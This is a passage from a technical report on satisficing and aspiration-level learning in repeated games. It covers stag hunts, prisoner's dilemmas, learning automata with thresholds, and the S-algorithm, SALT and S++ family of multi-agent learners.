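In the safe-B variant, two players who start with a threshold of 4.5 can only be satisfied at (A,A). Over a long enough block, they average about 5, and their thresholds rise to that level. Two players who start at 2 can be satisfied at either equilibrium. A single mistake at (A,A) gives one player 4 and the other 1, which makes both more inclined to play B. Leaving (B,B) takes two mistakes at once. If mistakes are rare, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at (B,B) and average about 4, so their thresholds rise to 4 and stop there.

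The result is less predictable when thresholds start too high. With a threshold of 6, no outcome satisfies anyone, and slow learners choose A about 44% of the time and earn about 3.45 on average. If the players then lower their thresholds halfway to that average, the next block starts at about 4.7 and leads to (A,A). If they lower them all the way at once, it starts at 3.45 and play moves toward (B,B).

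In the running example, players who start with low thresholds can still end up at (A,A). Players with a threshold of 2 also favour (B,B) at first, since a hare hunter who gets 3 after a partner's mistake is still satisfied. But as their thresholds rise past 3 towards 4, a payoff of 3 no longer satisfies them, and one mistake at (B,B) can lead to (A,A). If the blocks are long enough for many mistakes, the players spend part of their time at each equilibrium and average more than 4. Their thresholds then rise above 4 too, and from that point only (A,A) satisfies both players.

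### How cooperation repairs itself

The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case, because a player at (C,C) can gain by defecting. Bendor and colleagues explain in the 1994 paper why two learners still fail to learn this. Suppose both have a threshold of 2.9, just under the payoff for mutual cooperation, and a step size of 0.5. Both are certain to cooperate until player 1 trembles, which resets player 1's probability of cooperating to 50%. The table shows one possible course of play.

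| What happens | Payoffs | Player 1's probability of C | Player 2's probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trembles | | 50% | 100% |
| Player 1 defects alone | 4, 1 | 36% | 50% |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 51% | 62% |
| Both defect again | 2, 2 | 62% | 71% |

The first defection is a success for player 1, which becomes more inclined to defect. It is a failure for player 2, which also becomes more inclined to defect, but only because cooperating has just given it a low payoff. Once both defect, the outcome is a failure for both, and each moves back towards cooperation. As with moving thresholds, the search can end only at (C,C).

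The pattern resembles a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for a while as punishment. Rational players can use trigger strategies to sustain cooperation in a repeated game. The learners here don't plan to punish. Player 2 doesn't detect that anyone has defected, and its apparent punishment is only a search for a payoff above 1. The effect on player 1 is the same, because the extra payoff from defecting doesn't last.

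Cooperation recovers slowly near the end. A payoff of 3 is only slightly above the threshold of 2.9, so each joint cooperation moves the players less than 3% of the way to certainty, and another lone defection would set them back a long way. Recovery also requires the same partners to meet again, so that the victim can respond to the defector.

Mutual defection can last too. With thresholds of 2, if one player tries cooperating alone, both become more inclined to defect, as they did with a fixed threshold of 0.5. In the 1994 paper's version with rare trembles, one tremble can move the pair from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but moving back takes two.

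This differs from the result of Karandikar and colleagues, whose players leave mutual defection and cooperate most of the time. In their model, a player who receives 4 when its partner experiments raises its threshold above 2, so mutual defection no longer satisfies it. If the threshold instead stays at 2 for a long block, the player remains satisfied with mutual defection, and a few payoffs of 4 barely change the block's average. The definition of a protected equilibrium counts only harm to the partner, which is the right test when thresholds stay fixed during play. When thresholds move with each payoff, an unexpected gain can also make a player dissatisfied with what it had before and start it searching.

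In the prisoner's dilemma, Bendor and colleagues could not exclude lopsided long-run patterns in which one player defects more often and averages more than 3 while the other averages between 2 and 3. With symmetric payoffs, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible.

The repair of cooperation after a defection depends heavily on the number of players and how much weight they give to recent experience. If each player cooperates half the time while searching, a pair cooperates jointly in one round out of four, but a group of ten does so in only one out of 1,024. One member's defection also hurts each of the others less in a large group, so they react less. If a player weighs the whole past equally, one bad round hardly changes its behaviour, and the defector keeps its gain for longer. Bendor and colleagues therefore limit their claims to small groups whose members respond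 strongly to recent experience.

### Firms and political parties

The same test gives definite predictions for some markets. In 1998 Bendor and colleagues found that when oligopolists choose either quantities or prices and have no capacity limits, the only pure stable outcomes involve maximal collusion. When firms choose quantities, the ordinary competitive equilibrium fails because a firm that tries producing more lowers the market price and so cuts its rival's profit, which leaves that equilibrium unprotected. The firms need not communicate or know each other's profits. It is enough that each treats its usual profit as the standard to meet.

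When two parties compete on a policy scale, the only stable outcome is the median voter's favorite policy. *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2006) models elections in which a party meets its threshold by winning. The winning party keeps its platform for the next election, and the losing party searches for a new one. If some platform would beat every other in a majority vote, the winning party eventually adopts it. If no such platform exists, the winning platforms end up within the top cycle, the smallest set of platforms whose members each beat every platform outside the set.

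## The same learner with and without a threshold

The learners described so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what the threshold does. Roth and Erev's players have no threshold, but their steps also shrink over time. Karandikar and colleagues' players have a threshold but no choice probabilities. A cleaner comparison is to add a threshold to one learner and change nothing else. Chasparis does this in two papers from November 2025, the second revised in August 2026, using the running example as the test case.

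### One automaton, two versions

Without the threshold, the learner follows Cross's rule, except that with a small probability λ it trembles and picks either action at random. Chasparis calls it a perturbed learning automaton. A payoff of u still raises the probability p of the action just taken by su(1 − p), where s is the step size. The version with a threshold replaces u with a reinforcement φ, which depends on the player's aspiration level ρ:

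$$p \;\to\; p + s\,\varphi\,(1-p), \qquad \varphi = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \ge \rho\\ \max\{h,\; u - \kappa(\rho-u)\} & \text{if } u < \rho \end{cases}$$

The constant κ sets how steeply a shortfall cuts the reinforcement, and h is a small positive floor. After each round, the aspiration level moves a fraction sν of the way toward the payoff. ν has to shrink along with s so that aspirations always move much more slowly than probabilities.

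Suppose two players have long played (A,A) and expect 5, and one of them tries B and gets 3. With a step size of 0.06 and no threshold, that player's probability of playing B rises from 0 to 18%. With a threshold, the reinforcement is cut by κ = 30 times the shortfall of 2, or 60. This is more than the payoff of 3, so the reinforcement falls to its floor, h = 0.04, and the probability of B rises to only 0.24%. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) introduced this cut, but only for a limited class of coordination games with exact payoffs.

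### What each version selects

Chasparis states the results for symmetric games with two players and two actions. The table gives a player's own payoffs.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | a | b |
| Player plays B | c | d |

All payoffs are positive, a exceeds both c and d, and d exceeds b. Both (A,A) and (B,B) are then strict Nash equilibria, and (A,A) has the higher payoff. In the running example, a = 5, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 4.

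Without the threshold, (B,B) is the only stochastically stable outcome if a − c < d − b, which is the condition for (B,B) to be risk-dominant. (A,A) is the only one if a − c ≥ d − b and c ≤ b. With the threshold, (A,A) is the only stochastically stable outcome in every game of this kind, including the running example.

The condition c ≤ b in the result without the threshold means that a lone hare hunter does no better than a lone stag hunter. In an ordinary stag hunt the lone hare hunter does better, so the result doesn't cover any ordinary stag hunt in which (A,A) is risk-dominant. The calculation behind the propositions can cover those games.

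### The cost of a move

When trembles are very rare, play again reduces to moves between four settled outcomes, and only one player trembles at a time. The other player keeps playing its action with certainty, so only the player that trembled has anything to learn.

Suppose that player now gets a reinforcement of φ each time it takes the new action. After the tremble the new action has probability sφ, after another try 1 − (1 − sφ)², and so on. The chance that the player repeats it in every later round is

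$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-(1-s\varphi)^t\big) \;\approx\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\pi^2}{6\,s\,\varphi}\Big)$$

where the approximation is to the exponent and improves as s shrinks. The resistance of a move is minus the logarithm of this chance. Measured in units of π²/(6s), it is simply 1/φ, so moves that lead to a large payoff are cheap.

| Move | Payoff of the player who moves | Cost without threshold | Cost with threshold |
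|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch to (A,A) | 3 to 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Mismatch to (B,B) | 1 to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (A,A) to mismatch | 5 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/h |
| (B,B) to mismatch | 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/h |

Chasparis compares the outcomes using a method of the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell. For each outcome, the method draws one arrow out of each of the other three, so that following the arrows always leads to that outcome. Each arrow has a resistance, which is higher when that transition is less likely, and the resistances are added up. As the step size shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome that has the set of arrows with the lowest total resistance.

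Without the threshold, the lowest-weight set of arrows leading to (A,A) has one arrow from (B,B) to a mismatch and one from each mismatch to (A,A), for a total of 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. The lowest-weight set leading to (B,B) goes from (A,A) to a mismatch and from there to (B,B), while the other mismatch takes its lower-weight arrow to (A,A). Its total is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 0.78. The lowest total for a set leading to a mismatch is about 1.53, so the learner selects (B,B).

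With the threshold, the totals for the same arrows are 1/h + 2/5 for (A,A) and 1/h + 1/4 + 1/5 for (B,B). For h = 0.04 these are 25.40 and 25.45, so (A,A) is selected by a small margin. The threshold removes the advantage (B,B) had, which was that a player leaving (B,B) gets 1 and a player leaving (A,A) gets 3, but it doesn't make (A,A) easier to reach. Once both of these payoffs count as h, the only remaining difference is that each player gets 5 at (A,A) and 4 at (B,B).

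The costs also settle the stag hunts in the gap. Without the threshold, (A,A) wins only if

$$\frac1a+\frac1b<\frac1c+\frac1d$$

In the running example 1/b is 1 and the right-hand side is 7/12, so the automaton without a threshold doesn't select (A,A) however large a is. If (A,A) paid 100 each, a player would do better with A whenever the partner played A more than 3% of the time, and (A,A) would be risk-dominant by a wide margin. The automaton would still select (B,B), at a cost of about 0.59 against 1.02. Chasparis concluded in the November 2025 version that an equilibrium has to be risk-dominant to be stochastically stable without the threshold, but by the paper's costs this game is a counterexample.

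The threshold also has to cut reinforcement steeply. For both deviations to reach the floor in the running example, κ must be about 1.5 or more. With κ = 0.3, a player who leaves (A,A) gets a reinforcement of 2.4, and one who leaves (B,B) gets 0.1. The arrows leading to (A,A) then have a total resistance of 10.4, and those leading to (B,B) about 0.87. A gentle threshold therefore favours (B,B) much more strongly than no threshold, because it reduces reinforcement more for the larger loss. Fixed thresholds of moderate height had a similar effect on Bush and Mosteller's learners.

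In the safe-B variant a player who leaves (A,A) gets 4 instead of 5. With κ = 30 this also hits the floor, so the totals with the threshold stay at 25.40 and 25.45 and (A,A) wins again. Under Bendor and colleagues' test, by contrast, both equilibria last in this variant. The automaton can leave (B,B) without a disappointed partner. One player keeps choosing A alone, despite its poor payoffs, until it is certain of A and its aspiration has sunk to 1. The partner then trembles to A, gets 5 and stays there. This takes an extremely long time.

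### Routes the formula leaves out

The formula for the cost of a move counts only the most direct route, in which the player never goes back to its old action. A learner can also switch back and forth before settling on the new action. Suppose the step size is 0.01, and a player who has been hunting hare (B) tries hunting stag (A) while its partner hunts stag, and gets 5 instead of 3. The chance that it never plays B again is less than one in a trillion, but the chance that it eventually settles on A is about two in three.

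The reason is that each play of a rare action makes further plays more likely. Before its effect wears off, one play leads on average to 5/3 further plays, which is the ratio of the new payoff to the old one. The plays can multiply until the new action takes over if that ratio is above 1, but they usually die out if it is below 1. Chasparis's proof puts an upper limit on the chance of a move by treating the rounds in which the player tries the new action as fixed in advance, which misses most of the ways the move can happen.

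Counting every route changes the resistances but not which equilibrium is selected. Moves to a higher payoff then have zero resistance in the limit as the step size shrinks. Without the threshold, the resistance to leaving (A,A) is about 0.16 instead of 0.33, and the resistance to leaving (B,B) is about 0.86 instead of 1, so (B,B) is still selected. This remains true when the payoff at (A,A) is 100, because the resistance to leaving (A,A) never exceeds 0.33.

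With the threshold, the resistance to leaving either equilibrium is close to 1/h. It is slightly higher for (A,A), because the old action yields 5 there, which draws the player back a little faster than a payoff of 4 would. The threshold still selects (A,A), but by a margin even smaller than 0.05.

### The simulations

Chasparis simulated both versions on the running example, with s = ν = 0.06, h = λ = 0.04 and κ = 30. Each simulation length had 10 runs, some with exact payoffs and some with noisy ones. Chasparis recorded how often the pair played (A,A) over the whole run and at the end.

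Without the threshold, (A,A) was rare at every length, with or without noise. With the threshold, its frequency rose towards 1 as the runs got longer, and pairs often first reached (A,A) quite early. At these settings, even a settled pair plays (A,A) in at most about 96% of rounds, because each player trembles in 4% of rounds and picks B in half of those.

The simulations agree with the propositions, but the mechanism in the proof can't have produced their results. By the cost formula, a single tremble at (B,B) has a probability below one in 10^290 of leaving a player settled on hunting the stag alone, which is too small for this to happen in any feasible simulation.

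About once in 2,500 rounds, both players tremble to A in the same round. Each gets 5, which is satisfactory, and each player's probability of A jumps from 0 to 30%. Mismatches then barely change these probabilities, because they disappoint both players and the reinforcement is at the floor. Each further (A,A) raises both probabilities, and each (B,B) lowers them. By a rough calculation, one in seven of these double trembles takes the pair to (A,A) for good.

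A double tremble at (A,A) has no such effect. Both players get 4 when they expected nearly 5, and the cut leaves them with almost no inclination to repeat B. The threshold therefore makes joint experiments work in only one direction. This seems a better reason than the one in the proof to expect (A,A) in practice, and it doesn't depend on a margin of 0.05.

The result depends on the step size, though. With a step size of 0.01, a simultaneous tremble by both players raises each one's probability of A to only 5%, and the next matching round is about 360 times as likely to be (B,B) as (A,A). Small steps make a settled pair more stable but lengthen the wait for the good equilibrium. Chasparis notes that the wait may be too long for engineering applications, and suggests starting with large steps and reducing them later.

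The theorem takes its limits in the same order as the theorem for switching players, with the step size going to zero last. At the simulated step size, single trembles would matter more than double ones only if trembles were rarer than one in 10^290 rounds. The theorem and the simulations therefore describe the same rule under very different conditions, though both point to the same equilibrium.

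### Noisy payoffs

In most applications payoffs are measured, and measurements vary even when nobody changes action. This noise can mislead a player who switches after disappointing payoffs. Suppose two of Karandikar and colleagues' players, with c = 0.2, have settled at (A,A), and their payoffs vary evenly between 4.9 and 5.1. About half the payoffs fall below the aspiration level, and each player drops A about once in 200 rounds because of noise alone.

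According to Chasparis, the only earlier aspiration-based rule with a guarantee under noise requires the players to coordinate their exploration phases, with every player holding its action fixed for the same stretch of rounds so that each can average its payoffs.

The automaton handles noise better because a payoff only changes the probability of an action and never triggers a switch directly. Noise can make that change larger or smaller but never negative, so repeating an action always makes the player more likely to choose it again. Chasparis proves that play without trembles still settles on one outcome with probability 1, provided the noise is bounded and small enough that every measured payoff stays above h. The noise doesn't have to vanish.

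The cost calculation also requires the noise to shrink along with the other quantities, and each payoff to exceed (1 + 2κ) times the largest error. With κ = 30 and a lowest payoff of 1, errors have to stay below 1/61, or about 0.016. The steep cut that the threshold needs also magnifies noise. A player that expects 5 and measures 4.9 has its reinforcement cut to 1.9, and a measurement of 4.8 cuts it to the floor. The player still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

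### When the cheapest path leads elsewhere

The second paper extends the analysis to weakly acyclic games with any number of players and actions. In these games, players can reach a pure Nash equilibrium from any outcome through a sequence of moves, each made by one player who gains from it. Chasparis proves that when the learners use the threshold and h is below every payoff, only pure Nash equilibria can be stochastically stable.

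Selecting the payoff-dominant equilibrium also requires that, from every outcome that isn't an equilibrium, a sequence of best replies leads to a payoff-dominant equilibrium. The stag hunt meets this condition because a lone stag hunter's partner gains by switching to stag.

The condition fails with three hunters who must all take part to catch the stag. Suppose hunting hare always pays 4, and hunting stag pays 5 if all three do it and 1 otherwise. Starting from three hare hunters, two in turn must settle on stag and earn 1 before the third gains by joining. Those are two disappointing moves, each with resistance 1/h. Going from stag to hare takes only one, because once one player settles on hare, the other two gain by following. The threshold version therefore selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare, although everyone would earn more hunting stag. In general, the rule selects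 the equilibrium that takes the least resistance to reach, and its payoffs matter only through their effect on the moves that lead there.

The 2026 revision includes a case in which the threshold makes equilibrium selection less precise. Four computing tasks each choose one of two equally fast processor cores. Two tasks have size 3/2 and two have size 1, and the tasks on a core share its speed in proportion to their size. At every pure Nash equilibrium, each core has two tasks.

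| Arrangement | Speed of a large task | Speed of a small task | Load on the two cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tasks together, small tasks together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 and 2 |
| One large and one small task on each core | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Both arrangements are Pareto-efficient, since moving from either one to the other slows some task down. The tasks settle on the balanced arrangement without the threshold, but with it both arrangements are stochastically stable, and they came up equally often in Chasparis's simulations. The plain automaton favoured the balanced arrangement because the payoffs of disappointing moves differ, and the threshold removes those differences by setting all of those payoffs to h. The differences favoured the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt, but here they favoured the arrangement an engineer would choose to keep the busiest core's load low.

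## Starting with a high threshold: satisficing algorithms for software agents

Chasparis's automaton can stay at (B,B) for a very long time before a joint experiment moves it to (A,A). A programmer who writes the code for both players can avoid much of this delay by choosing the starting thresholds. If both thresholds start above every payoff in the game and fall slowly, they pass 5 before 4, so (A,A) is the first outcome that can satisfy both players.

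### Adding up the shortfalls

Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, proved a version of this for symmetric games with two players and two actions. If the thresholds start close enough to the efficient payoff and adjust slowly enough, the efficient outcome is the only long-run state. Kim's players don't switch at random when a payoff disappoints them. As Fujiyama (2007), in *Updating Valuations and Stochastic Dynamics on Coordination*, explains, each player adds up the gaps between the payoffs an action has earned and the current threshold ρ,

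$$V_k = \sum_{\text{rounds with } k} (u - \rho)$$

and plays the action with the higher total. Suppose two stag hunters have a threshold of 4.9, which barely moves in a few rounds, and happen to start with a mismatch.

| Round | Play | Player 1's totals (A, B) | Player 2's totals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | −3.9, 0 | 0, −1.9 |
| 2 | B, A | −3.9, −1.9 | −3.9, −1.9 |
| 3 | B, B | −3.9, −2.8 | −3.9, −2.8 |
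| 4 | B, B | −3.9, −3.7 | −3.9, −3.7 |
| 5 | B, B | −3.9, −4.6 | −3.9, −4.6 |
| 6 | A, A | −3.8, −4.6 | −3.8, −4.6 |

Hunting hare together gives each player 4, which is 0.9 below the threshold, so B's total falls each round until both players prefer A. After that, every round of (A,A) adds 0.1 to A's total, and both players keep choosing A. The thresholds have to move slowly because if they dropped below 4 before the players switched to A, (B,B) would start adding to B's total instead.

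Kim also found that the players take longer to lock in when payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict more strongly. In the example, if a lone stag hunter lost 10 instead of earning 1, the pair would stay at (B,B) for 15 rounds instead of three.

Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, reached a similar result with a threshold that moves towards the highest payoff the player has ever received, so a player who has earned 5 will never settle for 4. If the thresholds start high enough, the players reach the best outcome with probability close to one. Pazgal's players sometimes tremble in their choice of action, although Chasparis and colleagues list both models as free of trembles.

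Fujiyama changed one thing and got the opposite result. In that model, each action's value moves one step at a time towards the payoffs the action earns. A player compares the two values with each other instead of with a threshold, so nothing keeps the standard of comparison high. When players rarely tremble, they spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### The S-algorithm

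Stimpson and Goodrich wanted a rule for software agents with any number of actions, so they simplified the 1998 rule of Karandikar and colleagues. Crandall and Goodrich call the result the S-algorithm. A player repeats an action that met its threshold and otherwise picks at random from all its actions, including the one it has just tried:

$$a(t+1) = \begin{cases} a(t) & \text{if } u(t) \ge \rho(t)\\ \text{a random action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

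$$\rho(t+1) = \lambda\,\rho(t) + (1-\lambda)\,u(t)$$

The weight λ on the old threshold is between 0 and 1, and 1 − λ is the step size of the earlier sections.

If both stag hunters start with a threshold of 5, only (A,A) satisfies either of them until the thresholds fall to 4. Both therefore choose at random and reach (A,A) with probability 1/4 in each round. Any other outcome pays a player 1, 3 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2.67, and the thresholds fall towards that average.

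| Weight on the old threshold | Rounds to fall from 5 to 4 | Chance of missing (A,A) in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5 | one in five |
| 0.95 | about 11 | one in 23 |
| 0.99 | about 56 | one in ten million |

A pair that hasn't played (A,A) by the time its thresholds fall below 4 may still do so, because random play can produce (A,A) before (B,B). Starting too high also does little harm. With a weight of 0.99, a pair that starts at 6 takes about 45 rounds to come down to 5, and then the same search begins.

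In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, the S-algorithm does even better. The two payoffs add up to 4 when both players defect and to more than 4 otherwise. If both thresholds start above 2 and move at the same speed, their sum stays above 4, so at least one player is always dissatisfied with mutual defection. A lone cooperator earns 1, which never satisfies it, so the search can end only at (C,C), whatever the weight.

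### Starting too low, or too far apart

The result depends on the starting levels. The table shows where two stag hunters with a weight of 0.99 end up when they start at the same level.

| Both thresholds start | End at (A,A) | End at (B,B) | Repeat a mismatch forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 5 (and not too near 4) | almost always | almost never | never |
| Between 3 and 4 | half | half | never |
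| Between 1 and 3 | a quarter | three quarters | never |
| Below 1 | a quarter | a quarter | half |

In the third row, a hare hunter is satisfied even when its partner hunts stag, so it never changes its action, and the partner eventually switches to hare too. A pair ends up hunting stag together only if it happens to play (A,A) in the first round.

One low threshold is enough to cause this. Suppose one player's threshold starts at 5 and the other's at 2. As soon as the second player tries B, it earns 3 or 4 and keeps playing B. The first player's threshold takes about 50 rounds to fall to 4, and then B satisfies that player too. Two thirds of such pairs end at (B,B).

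Stimpson and Goodrich therefore require "high and similar" starting levels. If the weight is also close enough to 1, a group of agents will probably reach full cooperation in their social dilemma. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player splits M units between a private goal and a shared one.

They also proved a guarantee for a player whose partners always keep everything for themselves. Its best reply is to share nothing too, and if its threshold starts at or above the payoff for that, it learns to do so with probability at least

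$$1-\left(\frac{M}{M+1}\right)^{T}, \qquad T = \log_\lambda\!\left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right) - 1$$

Sharing nothing is the only satisfactory action for at least T rounds. With ten units to split, the guarantee is 59% at a weight of 0.99 and more than 99.99% at 0.999. A player with the higher weight also takes about ten times as long to settle.

### Guarantees for other games

Crandall and Goodrich asked in which games two or more S-agents can reach an efficient outcome, or one within a small margin of it. The agents need a range of thresholds in which some outcome satisfies all of them, every such outcome is efficient, and they always have some chance of reaching one. In the stag hunt, this range is between 4 and 5. Crandall and Goodrich showed that every two-player game has such a range. Among three-player games with two actions and payoffs drawn at random from ten values, only 0.38% lack one.

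That a good range exists doesn't mean that sinking thresholds will pass through it. One of their test games has these payoffs.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| Row plays B | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

The best compromise is (B,b). If both players start at 100, the row player's threshold falls to 88 long before the column player's falls to 75. From then on, A always satisfies the row player, and the players can no longer reach (B,b). The column player should have started lower, but neither player could have known that.

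The players can also keep each other from reaching the best outcome without either settling. In another game with three actions each, both players earn 100 at the best outcome. Once their thresholds fall below 91, some other outcomes satisfy one player but not the other. The satisfied player repeats its action while the other searches, then their roles reverse, and the cycle never includes the best outcome. This happened in three of 50 trials with a weight of 0.99.

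The S-algorithm can't take turns. In Shapley's game, where at best one player earns 100 while the other gets nothing, S-agents never settle and average about 33 each, while alternating would earn them an average of 50 each.

The analysis also assumes exact payoffs, which is its most serious limitation in practice. An S-agent redraws its action after even the smallest shortfall. If payoffs at (A,A) vary between 4.9 and 5.1, it would drop A about once in four rounds, while Karandikar and colleagues' players would drop it about once in 200.

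### Q-learners in the same games

The usual alternative in computer science is Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, moves it towards each new payoff, and mostly plays the action with the higher estimate while occasionally exploring. Two Q-learners that start the running example by choosing at random will value A at about 3 and B at about 3.5. Both then mostly play B, which earns 4 against a partner playing B, while an exploratory A earns 1. Like the learners without a threshold, they come to value A more highly only if their partner plays A more than 60% of the time.

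Crandall and Goodrich used a harsher stag hunt, in which two stag hunters earn 100 each and two hare hunters earn 50 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter earns 75 and the stag hunter loses 125. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 87.5% of the time. In 50 trials of 200,000 rounds, S-agents that started with a threshold of 100 learned to hunt stag together. Q-learners ended up hunting hare, as did WoLF-PHC and Exp3. WoLF-PHC is a relative of Q-learning that adjusts its probabilities faster when it is losing. Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms that minimise regret, the shortfall from what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.

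The S-agents also settled faster. In 50 random games with five actions per player, every pair had settled within about 100 rounds, while the other learners were still changing after 15,000.

In the social dilemma, pairs of Q-learners cooperated about 40% of the time, and WoLF-PHC and Exp3 learned to defect. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) explains why regret can be a misleading measure of success. One prisoner's dilemma pays 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 1 to a lone defector. Over 20 rounds against a partner who copies the player's previous move, always defecting averages 0.24 and always cooperating averages 0.6. The defector has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move the partner made. The cooperator has a lot of regret, because the calculation assumes that the partner would have kept cooperating even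 if the cooperator had defected. Against S-agents in this game, learners with more regret earned substantially more.

These learners keep a number or two per action, while current multi-agent systems often train deep neural networks. Many of those use policy gradients, which adjust a network's parameters to raise its expected payoff. A player without memory then plays A more often whenever A has the higher average payoff, as under Cross's rule. Two such players who start alike therefore have the same 60% tipping point in the running example, however large their networks are. A network that takes earlier rounds as input can base its reply on what the partner did, so the comparison with Cross's rule does not predict which equilibrium such learners reach, if any.

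### Partners who take advantage

An S-agent's threshold follows its recent payoffs, so a partner can manipulate the threshold by changing those payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gains the partner nothing in the long run. Suppose an S-agent with a threshold between 2 and 3 is cooperating. A partner who defects earns 4 instead of 3, while the S-agent gets 1 and starts choosing at random. On average, the S-agent defects once before it cooperates again, and the partner earns 2 instead of 3 in that round, which cancels the gain. The S-agent loses 3 over the same episode, though, so an indifferent or spiteful partner could keep hurting it.

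Against a partner who always defects, a threshold that starts at 4 with a weight of 0.99 takes about 160 rounds to fall to 2. During that time, the S-agent earns 1.5 a round when it could have earned 2.

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, manipulation does benefit the player who uses it. Crandall and Goodrich tested the game below. The payoffs shown are those of an S-agent choosing the row.

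| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| S-agent plays A | 4 | −9 |
| S-agent plays B | 3 | 2 |

The S-agent can guarantee itself 2 by playing B. Suppose its partner can see both its threshold and its next action. The partner lets the S-agent settle on B and earn 3 for a while, which raises the threshold above 2. The partner then switches to b, so B yields only 2. Because 2 is now below its threshold, the S-agent starts to search, tries A, and gets −9. That lowers the threshold below 2 again, and the cycle can repeat. Crandall and Goodrich call this pumping.

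Slow updating limits the damage. Each round moves the threshold by a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the payoff. Since the threshold can't drift away forever, these gaps cancel out over a long game, and the average payoff equals the average threshold. If the old threshold has a weight of 0.9 in each update, one payoff of −9 lowers a threshold of 2 to 0.9. With a weight of 0.99, the same payoff lowers it only to 1.89, so the S-agent can't average much less than 2.

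A third action can make the loss permanent. If the S-agent also has an action C that yields 1.8 against a and 1 against b, pumping will eventually bring the threshold to 1.8 while the agent is playing C, and a partner who keeps playing a can then keep the agent on C. A partner can exploit the S-agent without observing its internal state. In that larger game, WoLF-PHC learned from its own payoffs to push an S-agent's payoff below its guaranteed 2 at a weight of 0.99, but not at 0.999.

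### Learning where to put the threshold

Crandall and Goodrich address this problem with an extended algorithm called SALT, which occasionally resets its threshold to a higher or lower level. SALT records the average payoff that followed each reset and increasingly chooses levels that led to high payoffs. If it resets to its maximin or below, it plays the maximin action until the next reset. Against a partner who pumps it, SALT records low payoffs for high thresholds and so ends up at its maximin. They proved that its long-run average payoff is at least about its maximin in every game, whatever the partner does.

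The resets also remove most of the dependence on the starting level. In practice, S-agents don't know the highest payoff in advance, so in these tests each first played at random to find it, for a different length of time than its partner. This is risky in the harsh stag hunt. With a weight of 0.95, a player's threshold falls from 100 to 50 in about 20 rounds while its partner is still playing at random, so hunting hare can already satisfy that player by the time the partner stops. SALT did substantially better than the S-algorithm here. It also reached the efficient outcome in the game where starting at 100 had failed, because the column player learned to reset its threshold to about 75 and the row player to 100.

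SALT learns more slowly than the S-algorithm and needs more tuning in large social dilemmas. In random zero-sum games, it lost slightly on average to WoLF-PHC and Exp3, which can learn to randomize their actions.

### S++ and human partners

Crandall later applied the threshold to whole strategies instead of single actions. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, describe the result, S++. It starts from the payoff table and computes a set of strategies, called experts. Some offer a compromise and punish a partner who departs from it, some offer one without punishing, one plays the maximin action, and one is itself a learner. S++ estimates the most each expert could earn and discards those below its threshold. It picks one of the rest by the S-algorithm's rule, follows it for m rounds, and updates the threshold with the average payoff R from those rounds:

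$$\rho(t+m) = \lambda^m \rho(t) + (1-\lambda^m)\,R$$

In the running example, a threshold of 4.5 would rule out any expert that aims for (B,B). Unlike the learners that observe only their own payoffs, S++ needs the payoff table and the partner's moves.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player, two-action games over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, using six measures of success. S++ had an average rank of 1.2. The plain S-algorithm came fifth with 6.4, well ahead of Q-learning at 14.4 and Exp3 at 17.2. None of the 25 used deep neural networks, so the ranking doesn't show how satisficing compares with the learning algorithms in use now.

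Cooperation was harder to reach with people. In a first study with four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and a human reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++. The new version, S#, can propose a plan, threaten or praise before each round, and it favours experts that fit its partner's last proposal. Over three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without knowing whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Without messages, S# did no better with people than people did with one another.

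Pairs of S++ cooperated without messages as often as pairs with a human member did with messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call loyalty. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely stopped cooperating, because the payoff met its threshold. Many people did stop, and almost all of them earned less as a result. Many also broke promises made in their messages.

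None of the three games was a stag hunt, so the human tests don't show whether a machine with a high threshold could lead a cautious person from hare to stag. Hiding the partner's identity probably helped cooperation as well. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites earlier work in which people were less inclined to cooperate with machines than with other people in prisoner's dilemmas, and more likely to lie and cheat when they believed their partner was a machine.

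## Groups of more than two: benchmarks, moods and waiting times

An engineer who wants a hundred wind turbines or radio transmitters to coordinate usually lacks the information S++ requires. Several rules lead groups of any size to a good outcome when each player sees only its own payoffs. In the best-known rules, each player remembers a benchmark action, the payoff it expects from that action, and a mood that determines how readily it tries other actions.

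The benchmark payoff is an aspiration level that stays fixed until the player adopts a new action or gets used to a new payoff. It then becomes the payoff the player has just received, not an average.

### Four moods

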